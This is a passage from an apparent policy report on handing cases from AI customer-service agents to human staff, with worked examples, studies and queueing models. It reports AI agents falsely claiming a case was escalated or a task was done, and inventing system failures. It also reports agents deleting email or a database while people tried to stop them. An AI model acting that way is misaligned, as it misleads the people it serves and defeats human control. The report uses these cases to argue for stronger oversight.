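Complaints about Bilt suggest that better technology has not ended the problem. Bilt is an American company whose credit card lets customers pay their rent or mortgage. It relaunched the card with new banking partners in February 2026. In a letter to the CFPB, the consumer group Protect Borrowers (2026) alleged that Bilt's AI agents could not process basic requests and gave customers no viable way to reach a person. Protect Borrowers' *Bilt's Embrace of Agentic AI to Provide Customer Service Highlights Emerging Risks* (2026) includes an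 account from a law student in Boston, who said that Bilt charged her immediately but paid her rent almost a week late. When a bot texted her that the company was too busy and that she should email, she did so and got a generic automated reply.

Bilt has admitted part of this. Its founder, Ankur Jain, wrote in Bilt's *Annual CEO Letter* that response times had gone up and support had fallen short, adding, "That's on us." PYMNTS's *Bilt Faces Questions From Sen. Elizabeth Warren Over System Errors* reports that a spokesperson later blamed unexpectedly high demand, called the gaps in service "simply unacceptable" and said the company had resolved all outstanding issues from the relaunch.

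The two sets of complaints establish the pattern to look for, but neither can show how common loops are. People complain when something has gone wrong, and Protect Borrowers collected its examples from social media and review sites, partly with an AI tool.

An endless wait is harder to notice, because the person has a promise and no reason yet to call again. One bank customer told the CFPB that a chat agent had promised to open a dispute and give a provisional credit within 48 hours. Nothing happened, and a second agent confirmed that the first had never opened the dispute. The second agent made the same promise but could not give a case number, and 48 hours later the customer was talking to a third agent. A map drawn from the bank's procedures would have shown this customer as "dispute open, awaiting credit", but there was no dispute, so the credit could never arrive.

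The bank could have found the case by checking every promise in its chat logs for a matching dispute. Payments can be checked the same way. In a letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a press report that Bilt had withdrawn one customer's rent and never delivered it to his landlord, and that weeks later he still had no definite answer about where it was (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A daily list of withdrawals with no matching delivery would show such a payment within a day or two, whether or not the customer called.

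### Cases dropped between organisations

Bilt's customers dealt with one brand, but several companies provided the services behind it. Column Bank issued the new cards and Cardless serviced them. According to Warren's letter, Bilt's terms also provided for accounts at Evolve Bank to handle rent payments. Protect Borrowers named Decagon as the supplier of the chatbot's AI.

In the summer of 2026, Jordan Carey, a Bilt customer, found that his credit score had dropped 50 points in a day because a debt collector had reported an overdue payment. He said he always paid off his card on the day charges appeared. According to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers?*, a Bilt agent first blamed Wells Fargo and told him to contact the bank. When he posted about it on Reddit, Bilt blamed another partner instead. Nearly 1,900 customers had received mistaken collection notices.

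Bilt said the error concerned an earlier version of its card. It said it had alerted the collector and the credit bureaus, notified every affected customer and given each one reward points that ProPublica valued at $25 to $50. Carey's score recovered within a few days, which is fairly quick, but one affected customer was closing on a new house when the false notice came. The episode looks like a failure of proper completion, since a discontinued product was still generating debts.

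Each company in a chain like this can have a map with no dead ends. The collector has a dispute process and the bank has a complaints line. But if the bank tells Carey to try Bilt, and Bilt tells him to try the bank, the dead end appears only on a map that covers both. So the council needs one map of the whole chain, including the parts its suppliers run. At each boundary, it should use case numbers to compare what was sent with what was received. If the document store sends 1,000 payslips to the eligibility model in a week and the model receives 997, three people are waiting for decisions while their cases sit unprocessed.

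### Identity locks

The largest study of how stricter identity checks affect eligible people comes from India. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) uses randomised and natural experiments to examine biometric requirements in the country's biggest social protection programme, which provides subsidised food. In the state of Jharkhand, people had to prove their identity through Aadhaar, the national identity system, to collect their rations. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

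That figure covers the reforms as a whole, not just failed fingerprint scans. It also includes people who lost access "at some point" but got their food back later. Still, the harm deadline for food is short, so losing rations for even a month or two can cause harm.

In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues dispute how Muralidharan and colleagues summarised their own results. Drèze and his colleagues argue that the reforms brought "pain without gain", and that a short-lived "reconciliation", in which the state used electronic transaction records to decide how much grain to send, does not change that conclusion. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their interpretation. The two sides disagree mostly about how much corruption the reforms prevented and how much harm they did, but both accept that eligible people lost food.

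The obvious objection to giving the tenant another route is fraud, because "I've changed my number" is also what a thief would tell the desk. But the council can ask for different levels of proof for different moves. Changing the bank account that receives the benefit deserves a strict check. Handing in a payslip does not, because the money would still go to the account on file and an impostor would gain very little. For the stricter moves, the desk needs a form of proof that does not depend on the phone, such as a passport at the council's counter. (Keeping the desk itself running when the identity service is down is a separate problem.)

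### Late exits, powerless staff and people nobody told

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents from two databases, spanning 2016 to 2026, into 12 types of failure between people and AI agents. In 42 incidents, trying to stop the agent or transfer to a human did not restore human control. In another category, also with 42 incidents, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy. In 38, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. An incident can belong to several types, so these counts may overlap.

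The researchers warn that their counts show what the press and the databases recorded, not how often each failure happens. Their search also missed cases. They sampled 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside and found 23 that were relevant, which suggests they missed about 230 incidents overall. All 23 fitted the existing types, which gives some reassurance that the list of types is complete, at least for failures that become public. Neither database will include a tenant who quietly gives up.

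In several of the incidents, people had the authority to intervene, but the system kept going when they tried to stop it. An AI safety director at Meta watched an agent start deleting her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It deleted more than 200 messages before she got to her computer and ended the process. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. When the council lists what its desk staff can do, it should have someone perform each action on a test case and check that the payment run changes.

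Some actions finish before anyone can stop them. A coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of them the agent was highly autonomous. On a map with times, the last safe moment to stop such an action falls before it begins, so any human check has to come first.

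More often, a deadline expires because the case is in a queue. Warren read a chart in Jain's letter as showing that at the end of February Bilt was responding to only half of its members within its own target time. A customer whose rent was due on 1 March could have joined the queue in good time and still got an answer too late. To find people like this, the council should compare the date of a person's first contact, including failed attempts, with the date the option they needed expired. If it looks only at the date of the completed form, people who tried earlier will appear to have applied late.

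People who don't know about a problem are the hardest to find, because they have no reason to make contact. Warren's letter cites a Bilt customer who learned from his landlord that his rent had not arrived, and Carey found out about his supposed debt from a credit-monitoring service. Sometimes the person affected has no connection to the service. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not put them back.

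Payment records and direct outreach can reveal these people, but complaints will not. After the CFPB met Bilt about the relaunch, the company contacted customers who might have been affected and offered to reimburse overdraft fees, late fees and similar charges. That outreach identified more than 500 additional customers who were due a reimbursement, according to a 2026 CFPB statement. The council could do the same each week by listing every suspended claimant who has not replied and whose rent is due before the next payment run, and having someone call them. The tenant can't be reached on the number on file, so the list should also show when a number has stopped working and whether the council has another number, an email address, a landlord's contact details or a home address to visit.

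## Decide when to hand a case to a person, and transfer it

The tenant would still be stranded if every position on her map had a way out but nothing moved her case onto it. She needs a handover, which is the transfer of a case and responsibility for it from an automated step to the human desk. An escalation trigger is a condition that starts a handover.

### Five triggers

| Trigger | In the tenant's case | Depends on the software's confidence? |
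|---|---|---|
| Request | She asks for a person, in any words or with a button | No |
| Time limit | The latest safe moment for her position is close | No |
| Repeated failure | She fails the identity check twice, or keeps asking the same thing | No |
| High stakes | The next step would end her benefit, or she mentions eviction | No |
| Low confidence | The eligibility model cannot tell whether her payslip settles the mismatch | Yes |

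The first four should be unconditional, because the confidence estimate comes from the same software whose mistake the person may be trying to report. The eligibility model's confidence was probably high when it suspended the tenant, since the income record was clear, though wrong. If high confidence could block her request for a person, the people affected by the model's highest-confidence errors would never reach one.

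The usual objection to honouring every request for a person is cost, since some people will ask for one just to find out the office hours. The chat agent can offer an answer while they wait, but they should not have to try it to keep their place in the queue. People also need to be able to ask before login, because a tenant who fails the identity check will never see a button that appears only after it. Targets for keeping handovers low are risky because a supplier whose fee depends on a low rate has a reason to make asking difficult. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) also calls it a common misconception that a high handover rate means the AI has failed.

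The time-limit trigger only requires the service to track dates. The tenant's last safe day to ask for help is day six, so the service should transfer her case to a person by then if she has not sent her payslip. This trigger is the most likely to help someone who has stopped responding.

A case can be high-stakes because of the council's action or the person's circumstances. The council can list the high-stakes actions in advance: refusing a claim, ending one, recovering an overpayment, and anything it cannot reverse. Circumstances such as illness or an eviction notice are harder to detect because the software has to interpret what the person writes. The council should accept many false alarms when checking for them.

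Repeated failure can be hard to count because people rephrase their requests. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) includes 371 customer-support dialogues with a policy that calls for escalation once the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, even if reworded. A message that adds a question or new information does not count. The task is to judge whether the support agent was right to escalate, or not to, in its last reply. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, got 56% right when it read the policy and the dialogue directly. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, got 89% with high reasoning effort. Mazza and Levi also split the policy into narrow questions for the small model and used ordinary code to do the counting, which raised its score to 82%. A rival method that also searches for a program reached 86%.

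Even at 89% accuracy, about one judgement in nine is wrong. The council should also count events that require no interpretation, such as failed identity checks, returns to the same page and calls within a week. Three repeats is a lot to ask of someone with a rent payment due, so two may be a better limit.

### Frustration is a late signal

Some services hand over a chat when software detects that the customer is upset. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (a different team from the one that sorted the 695 incidents) followed 647 customer service workers, 302 of whom supervised an AI agent on simpler chats (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026). The researchers matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a worker had handled alone.

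| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats | Repeat contact within seven days | Customer rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the issue was beyond the agent | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| It never did | 35.0% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

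Handovers for technical reasons worked well, though the chats took longer. Handovers for frustration came late in the conversation. The workers who took over then sent fewer messages, averaging 8.9 compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and were less active in seeking information and proposing solutions.

Part of the gap may come from the customers rather than the timing. The matching used twelve characteristics but could not identify which customers in the comparison group would have become frustrated with an AI agent, and angry people probably rate any service lower. Workers' pay may also have mattered. Their pay for these chats depended on volume, apparently without the quality bonus they earned on others, so they earned nothing extra for improving a bad chat.

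Still, frustration seems better as a backup trigger than as the main one. If the council hands the tenant over after her second failed identity check, rather than after ten more rounds with the chat agent, the officer can work on her problem without also having to deal with her anger. Staff who supervise chats should also be free to step in before any trigger fires.

### The cost rule

Low confidence is the one trigger that needs a threshold, and a comparison of costs can supply it. Let p be the probability that the software's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and c_l the cost of having staff take the case. If the software acts alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates, the cost is c_l, assuming that staff get the answer right. It should escalate when

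(1 − p) × c_w > c_l

which is the same as

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

Suppose an error costs 50 and a review costs 5. The threshold is 1 − 5/50, so the software should act alone only when p is at least 0.9. Acting alone costs 10 on average at p = 0.8, twice as much as a review, and 2.5 at p = 0.95, half as much.

In the tenant's case, the council may lose a payment or two, some of it recoverable, if it wrongly reinstates her, but she may lose her home if it wrongly refuses her. With a review cost of 5, an error cost of 20 for wrongful reinstatement gives a threshold of 0.75, and an error cost of 500 for wrongful refusal gives 0.99. The same model therefore needs a much higher threshold for refusing than for reinstating, and in practice nearly every refusal will go to staff.

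The error cost must include what the person loses, because a wrongly refused tenant who gives up costs the council nothing in appeals or compensation. If the council counts only its own expenses, it will set the threshold too low and never see the harm to such tenants.

### When the confidence figure is wrong

The rule depends on the true p, but the software supplies only an estimate. Suppose the eligibility model is overconfident by 8 points, so that it reports 0.90 for cases it gets right 82% of the time. It will act alone on those cases, at an expected cost of 9 each, when a review would cost 5. If it is underconfident by 8 points, it will refer cases to staff that it would get right 97% of the time, and the council will spend 5 on each to avoid an expected loss of 1.5.

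DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that the threshold above is the only one that minimises expected cost when the estimates are accurate. They also prove that the cost rises with the size of any constant bias. They then measured how language models actually behave, using eight models: a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral). The models made predictions in five areas where researchers had records of what people really decided:

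- whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking
- whether a lender approved a loan application
- whether reviewers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic
- which of two films a user rated more highly
- which group a driverless car should save in a moral dilemma, as a side check.

In the first of two turns, the model saw a case with a hint about how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. The researchers compared escalation rates across different rule accuracies to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

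The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They come from a fitted line, so they can exceed 100%, which means the model would mostly escalate even with a perfect hint. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, 38 points higher than that of the larger GPT-5-mini. Neither size nor architecture predicted a model's threshold.

Nobody had told the models what an error cost in these runs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. If an error costs a council 50 and handing a case to a person costs 5, the council needs a threshold of 90%. GPT-5-nano's threshold would be close to that by chance. GPT-5-mini would usually act alone on cases it gets right only 60% of the time, at an expected cost of 20 each.

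The researchers estimated each model's confidence in itself by removing the hint and finding which accuracy level would have produced the same escalation rate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). On average, GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by as much as 27 points on toxic comments. A council that checked only the average would have approved it, so the check has to cover each type of case separately, including cases from small groups such as people who have changed their name or work irregular hours.

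On the moral dilemmas, the six models that took part escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the hint made little difference.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to correct the behaviour. They told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so the right threshold was 75%, and gave them more room to reason. The figures are the share of cases in which the model made the cheaper choice.

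| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that show how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice every time in eleven of twelve tests and 98.3% of the time in the other. The tests covered cost ratios from 2 to 50 and included the film task, which was not part of the model's training.

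Without the hint, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of four, where the choice depends heavily on the exact figure, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

So the fine-tuning taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. A council would have to supply the accuracy figures itself, by having staff check a sample of the software's decisions for each type of case and updating the figures as the cases change. The study also covered only two-way choices with known, fixed costs. Its models are no longer the newest, and their exact thresholds will date quickly, but the differences between those thresholds are a good reason to test any model a supplier proposes, and to retest it after every upgrade.

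### What a queue does to the rule

If the person has to wait for a review, its cost includes the delay as well as staff time. Suppose the review costs 5 and each day of delay costs the tenant 4. A five-day queue raises c_l to 25 and lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the rule, the software would then act alone whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The arithmetic is correct, but the rule allows only two choices: act now or make her wait unpaid. A third choice is a safe hold, in which the case waits, a named owner is responsible for it, and the harm is suspended. If the council keeps paying at the old rate during the wait, delay does the tenant very little harm and the threshold returns to nearly 0.9. The default payment in the council's guarantee provides this protection once. Each escalation also lengthens the wait for everyone behind it, so the desk needs enough capacity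 for the threshold the council has chosen.

The council can also reduce the work in each review by asking staff a narrower question. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this on reviews of scientific papers, which they divided into ten aspects such as originality and clarity. An AI model scored all ten, and a formula picked the aspects on which human judgement would add most, meaning those where human scores vary in ways the AI scores don't track and where that variation affects the outcome. With human scores on only three aspects, predictions of a paper's overall rating were almost as accurate as with all ten.

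A language model produced the human scores from existing reviews, so the result is probably optimistic, and benefit claims may not divide as neatly. But the idea fits the tenant's case. An officer who only has to answer "Is this payslip genuine, and does it cover the right month?" might take two minutes instead of twenty. This is a good way to settle a low-confidence case, but it does not meet a request for a person, because the tenant would still be dealing with the chat agent.

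### Two systems in use at companies

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that the British bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The agent asks questions, classifies the case and directs the customer to the right team. A separate component checks for reasons to end the chat, such as the customer wanting to stop or showing signs of vulnerability, and then guides the customer to other help, such as a direct telephone line to specialists.

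In testing, this component had precision and recall above 90% across the main handover scenarios. Recall is the share of people needing a handover who get one, so up to one in ten could still be left without one. Precision is the share of handovers that were needed, and it depends on how common the need is. Suppose half the test conversations called for a handover, and both figures were exactly 90%. The component would then wrongly hand over 10% of the people who did not need it. If only 200 of 10,000 live customers needed a handover, it would transfer 180 of them, along with 980 people who did not need one. Precision would fall to about 16%, and the specialists' line would be busy with people who did not need it.

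The bank measured handovers with a set of trigger phrases that real customers may not use. Automated ratings of frustration and empathy agreed with those of human experts only about 60% of the time, which is another reason not to rely on software to notice distress. A button for requesting a person is more reliable than any classifier because it works for everyone who presses it.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service system in China in which a language model can propose a handover, but fixed rules based on the state of the conversation decide whether it happens. The system counts how many times it has asked the customer to clarify and how many times a handover request has come up. The model can keep asking questions only until the counter reaches its limit.

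This design helps a council because an auditor can read the rules, a tester can check every combination, and a new model from the supplier will not change the rules. But Wu and colleagues treat a handover as something the conversation must qualify for, "rather than a single-turn keyword decision". Depending on the settings, a customer who asks once for a person may not get one. The counts also reset when the customer changes subject, so the tenant might ask about her suspension, then her payslip, then her rent, and start from zero each time.

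The council could keep the fixed rules but change them so that one request is enough to reach a person and the counters carry over across every topic and channel. In a review of live conversations, the company's system was right in 89.52% of sessions, compared with 79.00% for the older system, but the researchers have not yet fully measured whether it hands over the right cases.

### The transfer, step by step

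Once a trigger fires, the automated step may drop the case before a person has taken it over. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) is a draft technical standard that prevents this. The software reassigns the work only after one participant proposes a handover and another accepts it. Every accepted step goes into a log that nobody can edit afterwards. For the tenant, the sequence would be as follows.

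1. The automated step stops changing her case. It also cancels any timer that could close the claim while she waits.
2. It puts together the case file.
3. It offers the case to an officer who is on shift and has permission to lift a suspension.
4. The officer accepts by name, or declines and gives a reason.
5. The case system records the officer's name and the time. The automated step now lets go.
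6. The council tells the tenant who has her case and what happens next.

If the acceptance gets lost on its way back, the automated step will offer the case again. Each offer should carry the same case number so that a repeat does not create a second case with a second officer. The standard also allows a group or another program to accept work, but the council should not, because a case in a team inbox can be forgotten without anyone noticing.

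The case file has to let the officer start without asking the tenant to repeat herself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including the original goal word for word, the reason for the escalation and the evidence for it, and a next step clearly labelled as a suggestion. Shahid and colleagues add the current status and whatever is blocking progress. A benefits case also needs the harm deadline and a way to reach the person.

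| Item in the file | The tenant's entry |
|---|---|
| Her request, in her own words | "My benefit stopped and the income is wrong. I have my payslip." |
| Deadlines | Decision by the end of Wednesday, payment run at noon on Thursday, rent due on Friday |
| Reason for the handover | Two failed identity checks and a request for a person |
| What the system has done | Suspended the benefit on Tuesday, posted a notice, sent two codes to the number on file |
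| What is blocking her | She no longer has that number |
| Evidence | Payslip not yet received, and the disputed income record |
| How to reach her | New mobile number (unconfirmed), email, free after 3 p.m. |
| Suggestion from the software | Confirm her identity at the counter and take the payslip there |

The file should separate facts from the AI agent's account of them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking a tour reported a payment confirmation message that had never appeared on the screen. It then added events to a real calendar, using reservation details it had never seen. An officer who relied on a summary like that could spend a day looking for a payslip that nobody uploaded. Entries about the system's actions should therefore come directly from the logs of the document store, the identity service and the payment run.

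The tenant also needs a short message, such as: "Ms Shah in housing benefits has your case, because our identity check is not working for you. Please bring your payslip and passport to the counter by Tuesday. She will decide by 5 p.m. on Wednesday. If you hear nothing by then, call this number and quote this reference." *Agentic Metacognition* also advises telling people that a transfer is happening and why. The decision deadline is the most useful part, because the tenant then knows when silence means something has gone wrong.

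### When nobody accepts

An officer who replies "I don't have permission to lift suspensions" tells the council that the case needs someone else. An officer who doesn't reply could be at lunch or have lost their connection. Shahid and colleagues therefore log a participant's statement that it should not decide separately from a failure to answer. For short questions during a task, their draft also sets a deadline and a default that applies if no answer comes.

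The council can treat an offered case in the same way. Suppose the tenant asks for help at 10 a.m. on Monday, day six.

- At 10 a.m. the system offers her case to an officer on shift.
- At 11 a.m., with no answer, it offers the case to a second officer and alerts the supervisor.
- At 2 p.m. the case goes to the named officer who, under the guarantee, owns it from suspension to result. That officer can pass it on only to someone who has accepted it.
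- If there is still no decision at the end of Wednesday, the council puts the default payment into Thursday's run.

The offers take about half a working day, which leaves enough of the two-day limit for the decision. Until someone accepts, the automated step remains responsible for tracking the time limit and updating the tenant. It should tell her "We have asked for an officer and nobody has taken your case yet", which is less comforting than a promise but gives her a reason to try the counter too.

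The last item matters most, because it does not depend on anyone answering. A chain of alerts that ends in one more alert can fail at every link. (Keeping a desk available to answer during an outage is a separate task.)

### False handovers

A case has been handed over when a person has accepted it, is named in the record, and can either finish it or find someone who will. Several common practices look like a handover to the person being served but don't meet these conditions.

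The most familiar false handover is giving out a telephone number. The tenant has to call, wait and explain everything again, and if she never calls, nobody will notice. NatWest's direct line to specialists is much better than a general number, but it has the same weakness unless the specialist receives the chat record and someone follows up when the customer doesn't call. Another false handover is a ticket without an owner. The tenant gets a reference number and the dashboard shows an escalation, but nobody is responsible for the queue her case is in.

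Some transfers go from one program to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a system for managing blood glucose in which a safety component raises an alarm when its confidence in a recommendation drops below 0.7. The alarm first goes to a second AI agent, which can act on the recommendation, choose a more cautious one or involve a clinician. The patient has no human fallback until the clinician has the case, though the second agent may be a sensible filter.

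The worst failure is a false statement that staff have the case, because it gives the person a reason to stop looking for help. Allan Brooks, a Canadian man with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a state of paranoia during his conversations with ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). When he tried to report the chatbot's behaviour to its developer, OpenAI, ChatGPT told him it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now" for review, Futurism reports. He asked for proof, and it said the conversation had set off a critical moderation flag. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chats, wrote that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review.

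Users describe similar behaviour in agents that do office work and programming. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' reports of failures, and 679 of them (10.3%) involve an agent that claimed to have done something it had not. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents do this overall.

An agent seems more likely to invent system failures when it lacks honest options. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested a GPT-4o banking agent with requests it could not fulfil, and gradually removed the truthful ways to respond. While the agent could still send the customer to another department, step out of its role or reveal what it knew, it invented no system failures in 360 turns. After the researchers removed its data and forbade it to step out of its role, it told a customer that a transfer between the customer records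 and a billing module was taking longer than expected. The prompt mentioned neither a billing module nor a transfer.

This was one older model in artificial conditions, with a second model playing an increasingly frustrated customer. But the conditions resemble a common setup, in which a company instructs its chat agent to stay in character, keep its rules secret and not send people elsewhere, and then a system behind it fails. The simplest precaution is to give the agent a real handover to offer. (How agents behave during deliberate failures needs its own tests.)

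The council can also have the case system, rather than the agent, tell people "An officer has your case." The system should display this sentence only when the record contains an officer's name and an acceptance time. Staff can then search the chat logs each day for similar claims by the agent and compare them with the recorded acceptances, to find people who believe someone is helping them when no officer has accepted their case.

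### People who cannot use the offered channel

A handover can satisfy every rule so far and still fail because the officer cannot reach the person. If Ms Shah calls the number in the file, she will be calling a phone the tenant no longer has. After two missed calls, the record will show that the tenant did not respond.

When the trigger occurs, the service should therefore transfer the case and ask the tenant how the council can reach her this week. Staff can use her new number to arrange an appointment, but they should not discuss her claim on it until they have confirmed who she is. If an attempt to reach her fails, the officer tries another channel and keeps the case open.

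Telephone lines exclude some of the people most likely to need them. A deaf claimant may need text or a sign-language interpreter. Someone who lives with an abusive partner may not be able to talk at home, and someone with no phone credit may not be able to wait on hold. Others depend on a relative or support worker to speak for them, and staff will not talk to that person without permission on file. At least one route should need no phone or login, such as a counter or a home visit, and staff there should have the case file.

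A language filter can prevent a customer's message from triggering a transfer to a person. NatWest's agent rejects messages in any language other than English, and has separate filters against manipulation. Atreya and colleagues report that the language filter worked reliably, including against testers who used other languages to attack the system. But it would also reject a message from a customer who writes in Polish that someone is emptying her account. The bank's security concern is reasonable because it has tested the agent only in English, but it could keep such messages away from the agent and send them to staff with an interpreter. For the council, a message that the software cannot read should count as a request for a person.

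## Keep the human desk working when the automation fails

A handover needs an available officer, and officers are least likely to be available just after the automation has failed. The desk may be working normally but receiving far more cases than it can handle, or whatever broke the automation may also have cut off the desk's telephones, logins or records. Hiring more staff helps with an overload but does very little about a shared failure, because the extra staff can't use those systems either.

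### A one-hour fault and the day after it

Suppose a call-centre contractor runs one desk for many councils, and their claimants make 2,000 contacts an hour. The automation settles 90% of these, and the other 200 each need six minutes with a person. One member of staff can take ten cases an hour, so a desk of 24 can take 240.

Then the identity service develops a fault, and for one hour 60% of contacts need a person. The desk receives 1,200 cases and handles 240, which leaves 960 people waiting. When the fault ends, 200 new cases an hour keep arriving, so the desk can handle only 40 cases an hour from the backlog. Clearing it takes 24 hours, or three working days if the desk opens for eight hours a day.

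If staff take the cases in the order they arrive, nobody waits more than about four hours (960 ÷ 240). But everyone who contacts the desk during those 24 hours joins the same queue, so a one-hour fault makes about 6,000 people wait longer than usual.

Let λ be the usual number of cases an hour, λ* the number during the fault, c the desk's capacity and T the length of the fault in hours. Then:

backlog = (λ* − c) × T

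time to clear = backlog / (c − λ)

The result depends heavily on the spare capacity, c − λ. With 24 staff, staff are busy 83% of the time. Cutting the desk to 21 would raise that to 95%, which a manager could report as a gain in efficiency, but the same fault would then take 99 hours to clear.

| Change to the example | Left waiting when the fault ends | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | 24 hours |
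| Four more staff at all times | 920 | 11.5 hours |
| The fault lasts half an hour | 480 | 12 hours |
| Half of the extra requests never reach the desk | 460 | 11.5 hours |
| 24 reserve staff join when the fault ends | 960 | 3.4 hours |

### What happens when people hang up

Call centres often plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. Let μ be the number of cases one member of staff can finish in an hour, n the number of staff, and a = λ/μ the load. The probability that a caller has to wait is

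C = W / (Σₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ aᵏ/k! + W), where W = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

and the average wait is C / (nμ − λ). On an ordinary day the example has a load of 20 and 24 staff. About 30% of callers wait at all, and the average wait is 27 seconds. Nothing in these figures would warn the contractor that one bad hour could fill the next three days.

Erlang C has no answer for the bad hour itself. The load rises to 120, and when a is greater than n the formula's queue grows forever. Real callers hang up. The Erlang A model, which the Swedish engineer Conny Palm developed in the 1940s, adds a rate θ at which each waiting person gives up, so that average patience is 1/θ. If pₖ is the probability that k people are at the desk or waiting for it, then

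pₖ₊₁ = pₖ × λ / ((k + 1)μ) while some staff are free (k < n)

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ × λ / (nμ + (k + 1 − n)θ) once all are busy (k ≥ n)

The probabilities add up to 1, which fixes p₀. The share of callers who give up is θ times the average wait. In a heavy overload, that share is close to 1 − nμ/λ, and the queue levels off at about (λ − nμ)/θ people.

If average patience is ten minutes (θ = 6 per hour), the queue levels off at 160 people during the fault and 80% of callers give up. The average wait, including callers who gave up, is eight minutes. That would meet California's 15-minute limit, though the rule excuses outages. After the fault ends, the queue clears in about 32 minutes.

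In those 32 minutes the desk had room for only about 20 people from the backlog, and around 940 gave up, yet on a dashboard this looks like a quick recovery. The same fault causes both the 24-hour queue and the half-hour queue, and the only difference is whether people stay on the line.

Erlang A assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any member of staff can take any case, and that people who hang up don't call again. It also assumes that call lengths and patience follow exponential distributions, so someone who has waited an hour is no more likely to hang up in the next minute than someone who has just joined the queue.

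A fault breaks most of these assumptions. People call at the same moment for the same reason, calls take longer because the staff's systems are slow, and many callers redial. If each of the 1,200 people tries several times, the logs will contain several thousand calls, and the abandonment rate will be a poor measure of how many people need help. The contractor should match calls to people and count those who never got through.

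### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had this kind of overload when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but when a car's software is uncertain, it may send a remote worker a request to confirm that the car can go. The car then waits at the junction until someone answers.

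These requests ordinarily come from a few cars at a time, but in a blackout hundreds of cars meet dark signals at once. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, although some signals were out from noon. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and remote workers took longer to answer them. Some cars remained stopped at junctions that were already congested. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars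 was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

During those eleven hours, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency crews retrieved the rest. The stops add up to at least 53 hours of standing cars. Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

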